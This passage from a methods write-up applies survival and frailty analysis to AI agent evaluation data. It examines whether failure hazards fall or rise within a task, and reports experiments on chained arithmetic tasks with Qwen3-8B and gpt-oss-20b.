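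Frailty models, which give each task its own difficulty, estimate task-specific effects. *Systematic comparison of approaches to analyze clustered competing risks data* (Schmitt, Buchholz and Ozga, 2023) compares them with population-average models for medical trials at several hospitals, where the hospital corresponds to the task in agent runs. In a frailty model of such a trial, the treatment effect is conditional on the hospital's own level of risk.

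An analyst can convert task-specific results into averages. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, each task has a difficulty $\theta$, each AI model has an ability $\alpha$, and the chance of success on a task is a logistic function of $\alpha-\beta\theta$. They calculate the success rate for tasks of a given human length by averaging this function over the estimated spread of difficulties at that length. Using the average difficulty instead would make the curve too steep, because it would ignore the easy tasks among the long ones and the hard tasks among the short ones.

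A company that will use an agent on a broad mix of tasks needs the population average. Someone deciding whether to switch on the reasoning mode for a task they know is hard would do better with an estimate for hard tasks. Pseudo-observation regression can provide that estimate if the features include a measure of difficulty and its interaction with the reasoning mode. The estimated effect is then an average over tasks with the same measured difficulty.

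### Why a mix of tasks can look like a falling hazard

Averaging over tasks can also make a hazard seem to fall. Ord noted this about the survival curves fitted to METR's data, where the event is failure. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines what one can infer from such a curve about the hazard within a task.

In an invented example, half of the tasks are easy, with a constant 10% risk of failure in each hour of human work, and half are hard, with a constant 50% risk. The average risk in the first hour is 30%. Easy tasks then make up a growing share of the surviving runs, so the average risk falls to 24% in the second hour and 19% in the third. An analyst who sees only the averages might wrongly conclude that agents become more reliable as they work.

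Zhao shows that this ambiguity affects every curve of the kinds that METR and Hamilton fitted. Hamilton's Weibull fits had a shape parameter $\kappa$ below 1, which looks like a falling hazard. But if tasks differ in difficulty, the shape within a task, $k$, can be $\kappa$ or any higher value. A $\kappa$ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls ($k<1$), stays constant ($k=1$) or rises ($k>1$) within a task. In one simulation, the hazard within each task was constant, but the fitted $\kappa$ was 0.53.

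Repeated runs provide the missing information. In the example, a single run of a one-hour task succeeds with probability (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70, and two runs of the same task both succeed with probability (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. If all tasks were equally hard, both runs would succeed with probability 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The 0.53 is also the chance that one run succeeds at a two-hour task, because with a constant hazard two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run.

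Zhao's general formula is

$$P(\text{two runs of a task of length }h\text{ both succeed})=S\bigl(2^{1/k}h\bigr),$$

where $S(h)$ is the chance that one run succeeds at a task of length $h$. With $k=1$, two successes are as likely as one success on a task twice as long. With $k=2$, the equivalent task is only 1.4 times as long. The formula assumes that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is known, and that the spread of difficulties is the same for short and long tasks.

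Zhao applied it to METR's data. No interval in the main analyses clearly indicated a falling hazard. When Zhao used only pairs of runs launched at different times, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for all of the five strongest models in an older release of the data, and for three of the five models with enough such pairs in the newer release. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs, and only the tasks in the newer release for which METR had measured human times, the intervals didn't indicate a rising hazard for any of the ten strongest models. The data therefore don't support the claim that the hazard falls within a task, and the evidence that it rises depends on which tasks are included.

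Runs launched together may share a server problem, which makes them more alike than the task alone would and makes $k$ look too large. The restriction to different launch times guards against this. Zhao found no sign of such extra correlation, but the test had only a 5% to 13% chance of detecting a true excess of 0.1. In a regression on pseudo-observations, clustering by task accounts for correlation from a shared launch only among runs of the same task, not between runs of different tasks affected by the same server problem.

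### The same steps in shorter and longer tasks

Interpreting $k$ as a shape within a task requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. The assumption resembles budget invariance in that, under both, what comes later doesn't affect the early part of a run. METR's data can't confirm it, since each task has only one length. If early steps are harder in long tasks, success falls faster with length, but a model that satisfies the assumption can reproduce the same results.

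Zhao therefore built tasks that exist in two lengths. The language model receives a starting number and two lists, and has to calculate a chain of values in which each one depends on the last:

$$x_j=a_jx_{j-1}+b_j.$$

The short version is the first half of the long version, so the steps they share have the same correct answers. Each of the four preregistered experiments used 100 new chains and ran every version eight times. The table shows how much less often the model got all the shared steps right in the long version than in the short one. The replication experiment appears twice because it used two settings for the randomness of the model's output.

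| Experiment | Model | Steps in the short and long versions | Drop in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, pilot's setting | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended setting | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
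| Another model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption failed in every experiment. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

To find the cause, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only the first 24 values. The longer lists accounted for a drop of 11.5 points. Asking for 48 values instead of 24 added only 1.3 points to the drop, which could be chance. A sentence telling the model where to stop seemed to help slightly, which explains why the total drop was 9.5 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more values also made a clear difference.

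When Qwen3-8B received the correct value at step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about that of the short version. This suggests that the later steps were not harder in themselves, although restarting also removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input.

These were calculation exercises without tools, so the size of the drop may be quite different for agents that edit files or run programs. An evaluator could test the assumption on agent tasks by writing short and long versions with the same beginning and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. Running both versions of every task would allow the same paired comparison, with the task as the unit of analysis.
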